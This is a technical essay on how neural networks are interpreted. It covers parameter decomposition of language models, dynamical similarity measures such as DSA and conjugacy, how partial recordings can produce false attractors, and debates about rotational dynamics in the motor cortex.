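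The two-unit network from the first section shows what a part can be. Its weights form a table with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which turns the state (u, v) into (u − v, v − u). That is the gap u − v multiplied by the vector (1, −1). The four weights therefore amount to one operation: read the gap, then write it to the two units with opposite signs. A table that reads along one direction and writes along another is called rank-one. The method rewrites each larger table W as a sum of such parts:

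Wx ≈ p_1(q_1 · x) + p_2(q_2 · x) + …

q_c is the direction that component c reads, and p_c is the direction it writes. There may be more components than W has rows or columns, so the method can separate functions that share neurons.

Many sums of this kind equal W, and the difficulty is to choose one that reflects how the network works. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a second network to estimate, for every token, how necessary each component is, on a scale g_c from 0 to 1. They then run the model with each component turned down to some strength m_c, where

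g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A component with g_c = 1 stays at full strength, and one with g_c = 0 can have any strength. Training penalises the total of the g_c values, so that few components count as necessary. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions, trying random strengths and searching for the combination that changes them most. A further penalty discourages components that are necessary on many tokens, because these may combine several unrelated functions.

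The worst-case search is meant to exclude fake explanations. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every sentence in the data, each producing the right output for that sentence alone. These components would match the model's behaviour on those sentences without describing how the model works. The search rejects them because the output goes wrong when the components for other sentences are switched on as well. The search also catches pairs of components that cancel out. Removing both might change nothing, but removing either one alone does damage, so both count as necessary.

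The same requirement should prevent a problem with sparse autoencoders. Goodfire, where much of this work takes place, observes that larger autoencoders produce more and finer features rather than converging on one true set. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. But for transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

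### What the method has recovered

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research largely recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, but their method needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method less sensitive to its settings and applied it to slightly larger networks.

The 2026 version was the first to decompose a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, though it left out the roughly 39 million that convert tokens into vectors and back. The result had about 10,000 components, of which 205 were needed for an average token. One component responded to the word "it", and others to forms of the verb "to be". A pair of components made the model attend to recent tokens. This behaviour was spread over several attention heads, so a researcher studying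 the heads one at a time would have seen only fragments of it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also report that, with just the necessary components switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. Its predictions changed moderately when the worst-case search ran for 20 steps, but at 160 steps they bore little relation to the original model's. The robustness that is supposed to make the components trustworthy therefore holds only against a fairly weak search. Full robustness may be too much to ask, though, since a strong search can exploit tiny effects of unused parts.

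Editing the weights provides a more independent test. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one component's output and got the model to predict the letter "o" after the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, which makes a surprised face. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and they had chosen a task where the relevant components were easy to isolate.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post written at Goodfire, describes a more striking edit to the same model. The edit changed a single number, the strength of a component whose automatic label mentioned only German. Reversing the number's sign made the model's predictions of German no better than uniform guessing and barely affected English. French and Spanish were also almost unaffected, although the training had protected only English. Predictions of Italian did get worse, and a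 closer look suggested that the component was not purely German. Finding the right strength took about four tokens of German, compared with 32 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the decomposition had already used a great deal of German text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation the method needs by decomposing only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leaving the rest undivided. They applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token tables. Python programmers usually import the library numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd", and the model had memorised both. When they swapped the write directions of two pairs of components, the model completed each line with the other library's abbreviation, and its other predictions hardly changed. This is good evidence that the components correspond to real mechanisms, because the decomposition was not trained to make such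 swaps work. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge.

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied the method to single weight tables from larger models, then asked a language model to pick the odd one out from five examples, four of which activated the same component. It scored 22% for a table from Qwen-3-8B and 20% for one from Gemma-2-2B, while guessing would score 20%.

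Cao and colleagues' own method scored 57% and 62% on the same tables. The method differs mainly in using activations. Each weight component must switch on and off together with a feature in a sparse dictionary of the model's activity, and the components must reproduce their own table's output, not just the model's final predictions. Cao and colleagues used it to decompose all 72 tables of GPT-2 small. They dropped the worst-case requirement because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. As a result, their components are easier to interpret but have not had to pass the test that Bushnaq and colleagues consider essential.

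### Why the weights are not enough

Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone don't determine how to decompose a network. A table of weights can be split in many ways, and one needs the activity to tell which splits correspond to something the model does. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' method depends on data at every stage, since it tests whether a component is necessary by running the model on text, and the labels come from the passages that activate the component.

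Weights also have no meaning apart from what they act on. The two-unit network stores the sign of its input, whether that sign represents the answer to "is it raining?" or the direction of a motor. A classifier that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and we could not tell which from a complete account of its weights.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It interprets the weights of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, without running any images through it. The method finds the main directions in each weight matrix and matches them to words. This matching is possible because CLIP's training placed images and text in a shared space, which few networks have. The connection with the world therefore still comes from data, in this case the training data.

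Those who read activity patterns can also reply that the examples of colours, shapes and squares work only against methods that look at one layer in isolation. Intervening along any of the nine idle directions in the ten-neuron layer would have no effect, which would immediately show that the direction is idle. Transcoders take account of how one layer's activity leads to the next layer's activity, and some sparse autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's final output. It is also unclear how much harm the wrong dictionary does. Somebody who finds entries for "red square" and "red circle" has learned something true about the layer, and can discover later that both have the same effect on any step that depends on colour.

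Supporters of the weights answer that anyone who has to look at later computation to find the right features has already accepted their view. This is a fair objection to interpreting single layers, but it doesn't show that one must start from the weights, because interventions and recordings from several layers also reveal what the later computation uses. The two approaches are also converging. Cao and colleagues analyze transcoders as a special case of parameter decomposition.

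Interventions do not solve the problem of weak signals, however, because researchers usually choose what to alter with the same tools that detect strong signals more easily. They may therefore confirm the role of the easy feature and never test the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a large intervention can also overwhelm other causes, which makes one mechanism look like the only one. They recommend characterising the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking whether the known features account for all of it.

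Braun and colleagues' result raises the same problem for weights as for activity patterns. If a network's function leaves its hidden patterns largely undetermined, it leaves the weights undetermined too, since different weights produced the different patterns. Someone who studies the weights can explain how this network works, but not why it works this way when so many other networks would have done the same job.

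### Training as the explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand those lines and teach them to students, but they understand the trained network far less well. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be much simpler than the brains that result. The compact explanation of a network would then consist of its architecture, objective and learning rule.

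*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the difficulty that the result also depends on the training data, and an explanation of vision that included a large training set would not be short. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by describing the goal that each unit is trained to meet using only the information available to it. Such a description holds whatever the data are, but ordinary training sets one goal for the whole network, so it applies most directly to networks designed with a separate goal for each unit.

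Work on training dynamics makes the idea more precise, because it can explain why a network ends up with one solution out of many. The one-unit network again shows how. Suppose it has to learn to copy its input, so that ab should equal 1. If the input has a variance of 1, gradual training in the direction that reduces the error changes the weights as follows:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

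It follows that a² − b² never changes. If both weights start at 0.1, they stay equal and end at 1. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, they end at about 3.02 and 0.33. Both networks copy their input perfectly, and they had the same architecture, objective, data and learning rule. But the second has hidden activity three times as strong and is over four times as sensitive to errors in its weights, purely because its weights started at different values.

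Small starting weights therefore lead to the robust solution here without anyone specifying it. This fits what Braun and colleagues saw in their digit-recognising network, whose hidden patterns reflected the task when it had trained from small weights. The experiments on easy and hard features also show that the order of learning still affects the network after training. In both cases, the training history explains something about the patterns that we could not infer from the function alone.

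Studying how networks learn explains their general tendencies better than the details of any one network. The same 100 lines of code can produce many different networks, and reading the code won't reveal whether one of them has learned a certain fact or can tell when someone is testing it. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find that out. Knowing how networks learn can still guide that search, because hard and late-learned features tend to leave weak signals, which gives researchers a reason to look beyond the largest components of the network's activity.

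## Whether the same activity can come from different dynamics

Two quite different update rules can produce the same recording of a network's activity. A researcher who has the network's weights can compute what it would do from any state, but one who has only recordings must infer this.

Take two systems with one unit each, where x is the present value, u is the input and x′ is the next value:

x′ = x + u

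x′ = 0.5x + u

One system is a perfect integrator, which keeps everything it receives. Another is leaky and loses half its value at each step. If both start at zero, and the integrator receives the inputs 1, 1, 1 while the leaky system receives 1, 1.5, 2, both pass through 1, 2, 3. If the run is repeated with each system pushed up by 1 just after the first step, the integrator goes on to 3 and 4, while the leaky system goes on to 2.5 and 3.25.

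| Step | Integrator: input | Undisturbed | Pushed | Leaky system: input | Undisturbed | Pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |

After a push raises each system's state by 1, the integrator stays 1 too high, while the leaky system's error shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. The push therefore distinguishes two systems whose undisturbed activity is the same.

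The same ambiguity affects every recording of such a system. For any sequence of values and any leak factor a, x′ = ax + u reproduces the sequence exactly if each input u equals the next value minus a times the present one. A researcher therefore can't infer anything about a from the recording without knowing something about the inputs. If the inputs are known, the researcher can calculate a. For example, the leaky system went from 1 to 2 on an input of 1.5, so it must have kept 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 of its earlier value.

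The rule also affects what the final state could represent. The integrator's 3 is the sum of its inputs. The leaky system's inputs add up to 4.5, but its state is 3 because it gives recent inputs more weight (2 + 0.75 + 0.25), so it would be wrong to read that state as a running total. This supports the view that a pattern's content depends on how the network reaches it, although a researcher could also discover the weighting by comparing many states with their preceding inputs.

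Brains contain circuits much like the integrator. One of them holds the eyes still between movements by turning brief movement commands into a lasting position signal. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) describes how injecting kainic acid, a toxin that overexcites neurons, makes this circuit leaky, and how the leak is faster in the dark. Experimenters have also mistuned the circuit in goldfish with false visual feedback. Feedback that mimicked a leak made the circuit unstable, and feedback that mimicked instability made it leaky. Such leaks are easy to detect because few new commands arrive between eye movements, so a drift in the signal probably comes from the circuit itself.

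### Different patterns with similar fixed points

Networks with visibly different activity can also have much the same dynamics. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for such cases in their study of universality. They combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions (the function applied to a unit's summed input), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights into 96 designs. They trained each design from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

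One task was the three-bit memory from the first section. In another, the network received a constant number and had to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on it. The last was a version of the monkeys' colour and motion task, with two noisy inputs and a context signal.

To compare representational geometry, the researchers gave the networks the same inputs and kept the principal components that held about 95% of the variation in activity. They then looked for the linear transformation that best correlated two networks' activity. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function, though all of them performed well. In the memory task, every network's trajectories roughly traced the corners of a cube, but the exact shape depended on the network's design.

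The networks' fixed points were far more alike. For the memory task, the researchers started each network slightly away from each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The resulting maps of the eight stable points and the routes to them were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, each network had one fixed point per frequency, in the middle of a loop of states. Close to that point, a linear approximation of the network's dynamics oscillated at about the required frequency.

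There are several reasons not to make too much of this agreement:

- The comparison requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they were also the most likely to have different dynamics.
- In the task with two noisy inputs, the fixed points still clustered by activation function. The simplest architecture kept its running total along one direction in state space, while architectures with gates, which control how much of its old value a unit keeps, spread it over many.
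- One combination of architecture and activation function did not train properly on the sine-wave task, so it is missing from those results.
- The task itself forces some of the similarity. A network that must hold any of eight combinations of bits for a long time needs at least eight states that last.

Such a comparison can also miss differences in how networks select the relevant evidence. Pagan and colleagues constructed networks that did this in different ways, though all of them had line attractors.

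The study still gives good reason to distrust similarity scores based on geometry. On the task with two noisy inputs, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more closely than it did a trained network with a different activation function. A high score may therefore reflect the networks' shared design and little of what they have learned.

The comparison of dynamics also relied on what the networks' states stood for. To match fixed points across networks, the researchers ordered the points by the outputs they produced, which in the memory task are the combinations of bits. This makes the study hard to use as support for replacing talk of representation with talk of dynamics.

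### When two systems count as the same

To say that two networks have the same dynamics in spite of their different activity, one needs a definition of "same". The usual one is conjugacy. Let f be the update rule of one system and g that of another. The systems are conjugate if there is an invertible relabelling of states, h, continuous in both directions, such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Running the first system for a step and then relabelling the result gives the same answer as relabelling first and then running the second system. In Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, this is the precise version of the idea that two systems perform the same computation in different coordinates.

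For example, let the first system be x′ = 0.5x and relabel its states by y = x³. The state 2 becomes 8, and the state 1 stays 1. The first system takes 2 to 1 in one step, so the second must take 8 to 1. Its rule is y′ = y/8. The two systems are therefore conjugate, even though each step halves the state in the first and divides it by eight in the second.

A perfect integrator without input, x′ = x, is not conjugate to either of them. Every one of its states is a fixed point, whereas the leaky systems have only one, and relabelling the states cannot change the number of fixed points. Conjugacy therefore groups slow leaks with fast ones and separates both from a perfect integrator. This can be the wrong grouping for practical purposes. Over ten steps, a system that keeps 99% of its value at each step retains about 90% of it and so behaves much like the perfect integrator, yet it is conjugate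 to the system that keeps only a thousandth at each step.

Topological equivalence is looser than conjugacy, because it requires the trajectories to match in shape and direction but not in timing. *Algorithms and topological invariants for dynamic systems* (2026) notes that conjugacy preserves the period of a closed loop, while topological equivalence need not. A network could therefore oscillate twice as fast as another and still be equivalent to it. *Topological Characteristics for the Analysis of Vector Fields* (2026) gives the example of a state that spirals into a fixed point and one that approaches it without circling, which are also topologically equivalent. A stricter definition requires the relabelling and its inverse to be smooth. Under that definition the leak factors have to match, and the cube no longer qualifies because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero.

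*Improving the language for describing neural computation*, a project statement from the Champalimaud Foundation, says that the field often overemphasizes fixed points and similar features when interpreting dynamics. The slow leak example supports this view, because over a ten-step task the rate of the leak matters much more than whether the system would eventually lose everything.

### Comparing dynamics from recordings

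Nobody can test conjugacy directly from recordings, because the relabelling could be almost any function. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) proposed a practical substitute, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). It uses a delay embedding, then a linear fit, then an alignment.

A delay embedding places each recorded value next to several earlier ones. This can recover information that a single measurement lacks. Suppose a system produces the repeating sequence 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87. The value 0.87 leads once to 0.87 and once to 0, so the present value does not determine the next one. The last two values do, by a simple rule:

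x_(t+1) = x_t − x_(t−1)

A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens guarantees that enough delayed values can reconstruct a system even from a partial recording, under suitable conditions.

The next stage fits a linear rule to the delayed values. It may seem strange to describe a nonlinear network in this way, but many nonlinear rules become linear once one keeps track of more quantities. For example, the rule

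p′ = 0.5p

q′ = 0.9q + p²

is nonlinear because of the p². If one treats p² as a third quantity, s, then s′ = 0.25s and q′ = 0.9q + s, and all three equations are linear. In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed how to describe a system linearly through its effect on measurements of its state, though this can take infinitely many measurements. DSA uses delayed values as the measurements, reduces them to a limited number of combinations, and finds the matrix A that best predicts the next step.

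Finally, DSA aligns the matrices from the two systems, A_x and A_y:

d = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and C can be any rotation or reflection of the axes. If d is zero, the two fitted rules are the same apart from the direction of the axes. Ostrow and colleagues also use a version that measures the difference as an angle between 0 and π.

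They first tested DSA on 240 networks with 50 units each, trained on the three-bit memory task. The networks differed in architecture, activation function and learning rate. A standard comparison of the shapes of their trajectories separated the architectures. DSA gave distances close to zero, and a classifier using these distances identified a network's architecture hardly better than chance. This agrees with the findings of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, but a measure that returned zero for every pair of systems would also have passed this test.

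A second test rules that out. It used three kinds of noisy network that gather evidence for one of two choices. The first had two attractors, and its activity moved away from the middle by itself. The second had a line attractor, and the third was leaky, with activity that decayed to a single stable point. As in the integrator example, Ostrow and colleagues chose inputs for the second and third kinds that made their average trajectories indistinguishable from those of the first. They simulated 100 networks of each kind, with 200 noisy trajectories per network. DSA separated the three kinds almost perfectly, but comparing the shapes of the trajectories failed to separate them.

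The comparison of shapes used only the averages, so it could hardly have succeeded. DSA used the single runs, where noise pushes the state slightly off course and the network's response to each push reveals its dynamics. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) supports this explanation. It introduces a measure that compares the noisy trajectories, taking into account their order in time. This measure also separated networks with different dynamics, while measures based on average trajectories, or on the noise at each moment separately, did not. Recordings of activity can therefore contain evidence about dynamics, but averaging over trials removes much of it.

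Two further tests used a ring attractor, a loop of stable states that a brain can use to keep track of which way the head is facing. When Ostrow and colleagues deformed the ring without breaking it, the DSA distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. When they removed neurons so that the ring became a line, the distance rose to almost π/2. They also used DSA to compare how statistics of networks' weights and activations changed during training. A classifier could then identify which of four learning rules had trained a network with 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 55% in earlier work on the same data.

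DSA also requires choices that can affect the result, such as the number of delays and the number of combinations to keep. Before applying DSA to the memory networks, Ostrow and colleagues kept only ten principal components of the activity, because the others held very little variance. Dropping the others is probably harmless for a task whose states form a cube, but Lampinen and colleagues' work on weak signals suggests that it could be a mistake elsewhere. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of how many combinations to keep, using a threshold that separates signal from noise. In a test on a chaotic system with three variables spread over 128 measurements, this method correctly found three dimensions at moderate levels of noise. The paper also makes the alignment faster, but the alignment is still limited to a rotation or something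 close to one.

### Why a rotation is the wrong test of conjugacy

In July 2026, Godara and colleagues proved that two systems can be conjugate even when no rotation aligns the matrices DSA compares, and that a rotation can align the matrices of two systems that are not conjugate.

A pair of linear systems shows how the first failure arises:

a′ = 0.5a + b, b′ = 0.25b

c′ = 0.5c, b′ = 0.25b

Setting c = a + 4b turns the first system into the second, so they are conjugate. But no rotation can align their matrices, because rotation preserves the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is 1.3125 for the first system and 0.3125 for the second. In practice, DSA rescales the data before fitting the matrices, which can remove a linear difference like this one. Godara and colleagues tested nonlinear relabellings, which are harder to remove.

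One of their experiments used the delay embeddings for which DSA was designed. They took a simple system that shrinks towards a fixed point and relabelled its states with a wavy but invertible function. This left the dynamics unchanged, so a measure of conjugacy should have stayed near zero, but the DSA distance rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the waves became stronger or more numerous. In another experiment, they described the same set of systems with two different lists of measurements. The distances between the systems should not have depended on the list, but DSA's distances correlated at only 0.67 with the reference values.

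Two systems illustrate the second failure. In one, the state is a row of coin tosses, endless in both directions, and the whole row moves one place at each step. The other does the same with throws of a three-sided die. The coin system has two fixed points, all heads and all tails, while the die system has three, so they cannot be conjugate. Yet their full Koopman descriptions, with infinitely many measurements, differ only by a rotation. The problem therefore doesn't come from DSA's approximations, and more data would not fix it.

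These rows of coins and dice are very different from trained networks, and the proof doesn't show how often DSA confuses networks that people study. The false differences seem more worrying in practice, because the codes in two animals' brains could easily differ in nonlinear ways. Ostrow and colleagues had suggested that anyone interested only in conjugacy could let C be any invertible matrix. This helps with false differences but makes the problem of false matches worse, since even more alignments would then correspond to no relabelling of states.

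Godara and colleagues propose a repair, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA). It starts with a family of candidate relabellings and works out, for each candidate h, the matrix P that describes how h changes the measurements. It then checks whether the fitted matrices F and G of the two systems satisfy

PF ≈ GP

Every alignment that CSA considers therefore comes from an actual relabelling. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08 in the experiment with the wavy function, and its correlation with the reference values was 0.98 in the experiment with two lists of measurements.

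But in every experiment, CSA received a family of relabellings that included the right one. Nobody has such a family for two brains, or for a brain and a model of it. Godara and colleagues say they wanted to isolate a mathematical problem, not offer a finished tool. The repair shows what a valid test would have to do and how much a researcher would need to know before running one.

### Inputs and unrecorded neurons

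Conjugacy, as defined above, applies to systems that run without input, but brains receive input all the time. Noise in the input can mislead a researcher who uses it as a source of small disturbances. Suppose a leaky unit keeps half its value at each step, and half of each fluctuation in its input also carries over to the next step. The unit's deviations then last longer than its own leak would allow. A researcher who uses one deviation to predict the next will estimate that the unit keeps 0.8 of its value, because if the unit keeps a fraction a and the input a fraction c, the estimate is

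(a + c) / (1 + ac)

which is 1/1.25 here. *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling neural activity and behaviour together, includes measured inputs for this reason. Without them, the dynamics of the input can look like those of the brain area that receives it.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extended DSA to deal with the problem. Their method fits

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t

where A describes the recurrent dynamics and B the way the input enters. They can then compare two systems by A, by B or by both together.

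Estimating B is difficult when most of the network is unrecorded. An input also reaches the unrecorded neurons, which pass it on to the recorded ones a little later. An ordinary fit wrongly counts these delayed effects as direct effects of the input. Huang and colleagues avoid this error with a technique from control engineering that estimates a hidden state from past activity and inputs.

They tested the method on four kinds of simulated network, made by combining two versions of A with two of B. Each network had 20 dimensions, of which they recorded two. They scored how well each method grouped networks that shared A or B, with 1 as the best possible score. In a sample run, DSA scored 0.60 for A and the new method scored 0.94. For B, which DSA does not estimate, an ordinary fit scored 0.19 and the new method scored 0.83. The new method requires the inputs or something close to them. In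 real experiments, a researcher often has only the stimulus, which other brain areas transform before it reaches the recorded neurons.

Huang and Rajan (2026) describe two applications in a blog post also titled *InputDSA*. In the first, recurrent networks controlled artificial flies that had learned to find the source of an odour in a simulated wind. The five best and five worst of 15 agents differed clearly in how input affected them, but not significantly in their recurrent dynamics. The second used neural recordings from rats that had to turn towards the side with more clicks. An earlier study had estimated when a rat commits to its choice. The clicks strongly influenced neural activity before this moment, and the recurrent dynamics became stronger and longer-lasting after it. The main comparison uses 21 sessions from one rat.

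InputDSA also aligns systems only by rotation, so two conjugate systems can still be a large distance apart. Huang and colleagues use this restriction because a rotation preserves how far an input of a given strength can move the state, while other changes of coordinates generally don't. Two conjugate systems may therefore differ in ways that matter to a researcher studying how strongly a stimulus can steer a network. Godara and colleagues accept that relations other than conjugacy can matter, provided that the researcher states which one a claim requires.

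### False attractors from small recordings

Leaving some neurons unrecorded can lead researchers to infer a mechanism that the brain does not have, which is a worse error than a biased estimate. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two simulated circuits that both add up their input over time.

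One circuit was a line attractor, in which the running total sustains itself. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its activity to the next. In the simplest chain, stage 1 receives the input and every other stage copies what the previous one held a step earlier. The sum across a chain of 100 stages is then the total of the last 100 inputs. Each input eventually drops off the end, so nothing in the circuit sustains itself. Qian and colleagues used a chain with extra connections from every stage to the last. Such chains tolerate small errors in their connections better than line attractors do, so a brain might well use one.

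The researchers recorded 5% of each circuit's neurons and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions, a common method for real recordings. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained an approximate line attractor. The usual score for this compares the two slowest directions in the fitted model:

score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the times that activity along those directions takes to decay. Earlier work had treated a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means that the slowest direction lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. For the chain, this direction was entirely an artefact.

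Qian and colleagues explain that a model with five hidden dimensions is too small to contain a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only through activity that sustains itself. Unrecorded stages of the chain also supply slowly changing input to the recorded ones, much like the persistent input to the leaky unit. A model that omits the unrecorded stages represents the slowness as a property of the recorded neurons.

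When the real circuit was a symmetric line attractor, however, the fitted model recovered it even from a small sample of neurons, and symmetric circuits without an attractor did not produce false ones. So if a fitted model lacks a line attractor, that is some evidence against a simple one in the circuit, but finding one is much weaker evidence for it. Qian and colleagues found that partial recordings of nonlinear networks could also produce false fixed points and limit cycles. Delay embeddings did not seem to distinguish the chain from the line attractor, which is a problem for DSA because it depends on them.

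In the research programme described earlier, a trained network that stands in for part of a brain may therefore match every recorded neuron and still work differently from the brain. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) raises a similar problem for single cells. It tested models on a classic set of equations for the nerve impulse, giving the models only the current and the voltage. It concludes that recovering the hidden states does not show that a model has recovered the mechanism.

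Knowing how neurons are wired can help distinguish between dynamics that produce similar activity. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons drives another. A model without constraints mostly missed this connection and relied on false recurrent activity within the second group. When the researchers briefly drove the model to an extreme state, it oscillated in a way that the circuit did not. Another model was given a map of which connections existed between the two groups, but not their strengths. It recovered the connections' signs and relative strengths, and returned from the disturbance much as the circuit did. Brain activity and a wiring diagram can therefore constrain each other, even if neither is enough alone.

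### Disturbing a brain and running a network

The most direct way to tell the dynamics apart is to push the activity, as described at the start of this section. In Qian and colleagues' two circuits, the effect of a push along the line attractor would last, while the effect of a push to one stage of the chain would travel to the end and disappear. Qian and colleagues recommend such experiments to anyone who believes they have found an attractor in a brain.

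*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) builds stimulation into the fitting method. It gives conditions under which recordings with stimulation determine the hidden state, apart from a shift and a linear change of coordinates. Two of the conditions are that different hidden states produce different recordings and that the data also include periods without stimulation. When the researchers applied the method to electrodes in human brains, stimulation overwhelmed the electrodes that delivered it, so they could not record activity where they had changed it. They had to leave out those channels and infer the effect of stimulation from the rest.

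Much of this work is unnecessary with an artificial network, because a researcher who has the weights can rerun the network from the same state with any input or none. The researcher can tell whether a trained network is a perfect integrator or a leaky one by perturbing its state and watching whether the perturbation decays, or by calculating the Jacobian. Unknown inputs and unrecorded neurons are problems only for people without this access, such as outside researchers who can send text to a company's model but cannot inspect its internal states.

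Researchers with full access to an artificial network know which rule produced its activity, but they still have to make choices when they analyse it. A recurrent network's fixed points depend on its input, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to choose which input to hold constant while searching for fixed points. They kept the signals that defined the task and set the changing ones to zero. A numerical search can also miss fixed points, and knowing two update rules exactly does not provide the relabelling that would show them to be conjugate. Researchers also have to decide which differences between rules matter for what they want to explain.

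## Whether dynamics limit what a network can do and learn

A difference between update rules matters if it stops a network from doing something. One rule might prevent certain sequences of activity even though the network regularly produces every pattern in them. Someone who knew only the available patterns would then expect the network to perform tasks it can't. Neuroscientists have looked for such limits mostly in the motor cortex, which directs voluntary movement, and where they were already arguing about whether neurons represent movements or generate them.

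### Tuning and rotation in the motor cortex

Many neurons in the motor cortex fire most for reaches in one direction, and less the further a reach departs from it. On the representational view, their firing stands for features of the movement such as its direction or speed. A common model makes a neuron's firing during a reach at angle θ proportional to

(1 + cos(θ − θ_n)) / 2

where θ_n is the neuron's preferred direction. The value is 1 for the preferred direction, 0.5 for a reach at right angles to it and 0 for the opposite direction. Researchers can predict a reach quite well by adding up the preferred directions of many neurons, each weighted by its firing. Engineers have relied on this view to build prosthetic limbs for paralysed patients.

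The alternative is that the population works as a pattern generator. Mark Churchland and colleagues (2012) proposed that preparing a reach puts the motor cortex into a particular starting state, after which its dynamics produce the changing signals that the muscles need. They followed the first six principal components of monkeys' activity during reaches and found that the state rotated, in the same direction for different reaches. They fitted the equation

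dX/dt = MX

where X lists the six components and M is a matrix that allows only rotation. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, describe a strong form of the hypothesis. Inputs from elsewhere are negligible during the movement, so the starting state alone determines the trajectory. A neuron's preferred direction can then change partway through a reach, because the neuron contributes one component of a changing signal and does not stand for a direction.

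Rotations alone do not favour this view, because neurons simply tuned to movement can produce them too. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated 200 neurons with ordinary cosine tuning. They varied the delay between firing and movement across neurons, as in real recordings, and the standard analysis found rotations about as strong as those in monkeys. To distinguish tuning from dynamics, they shuffled which reach each recording belonged to, independently for each neuron, then kept swapping until the correlations between neurons were nearly restored. Rotations in the tuned neurons did not weaken significantly (p = 0.71), but those in a simulated pattern generator and in recordings from a monkey's motor cortex became much weaker (p < 0.001 for both).

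Michaels and colleagues also trained a recurrent network of 200 units to produce the hand velocities for 13 reaches. Nobody had built directional tuning into it, yet a cosine model explained 63% of the variation in an average unit's activity, and the weighted sum of preferred directions predicted the reaches well. But the preferred directions shifted rapidly once a movement began. Two planes of rotation accounted for 54% of the variance in the network's activity, compared with 56% in the monkey's. Decoding direction successfully therefore doesn't show that single neurons have fixed preferred directions. The result is a weaker argument against representation in general, because the network received the target's direction as input and training made a weighted sum of its units equal the velocity, so the population carried that information and the output depended on it.

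Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) made the main objection to treating rotations as a mechanism, in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*. If one neuron's firing follows a cosine over time and another's follows a sine, plotting one against the other gives a circle, whether the two neurons drive each other or some other area excites one before the other. Lebedev and colleagues reanalysed Churchland's recordings of 218 neurons during 108 kinds of reach, and found that the neurons reached their peak firing in roughly the same order each time. They then simulated 218 neurons with no tuning, each peaking a millisecond after the one before. The simulation also produced rotations as long as the start of the sequence varied between reaches, but produced none when all the neurons peaked together.

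They also criticised Michaels and colleagues' shuffling. In Churchland's data, trajectories were still visibly curved after a simple shuffle, but the rotation analysis returned only noise. Shuffling may therefore prevent the analysis from detecting rotations that are still there.

Rotations are also less general than we might expect a basic mechanism of movement to be. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) reports no rotations when monkeys grasped. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in both motor and sensory areas after a load pushed a monkey's arm, so rotations can occur while the brain is responding to incoming signals.

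### Learning to steer a cursor

A brain–computer interface allows a stronger test, because the researcher decides which activity the animal has to produce. Electrodes record activity in the motor cortex, and a computer uses a fixed formula, called a mapping, to convert it into the velocity of a cursor. When the researcher changes the mapping, the animal has to change its activity to regain control of the cursor.

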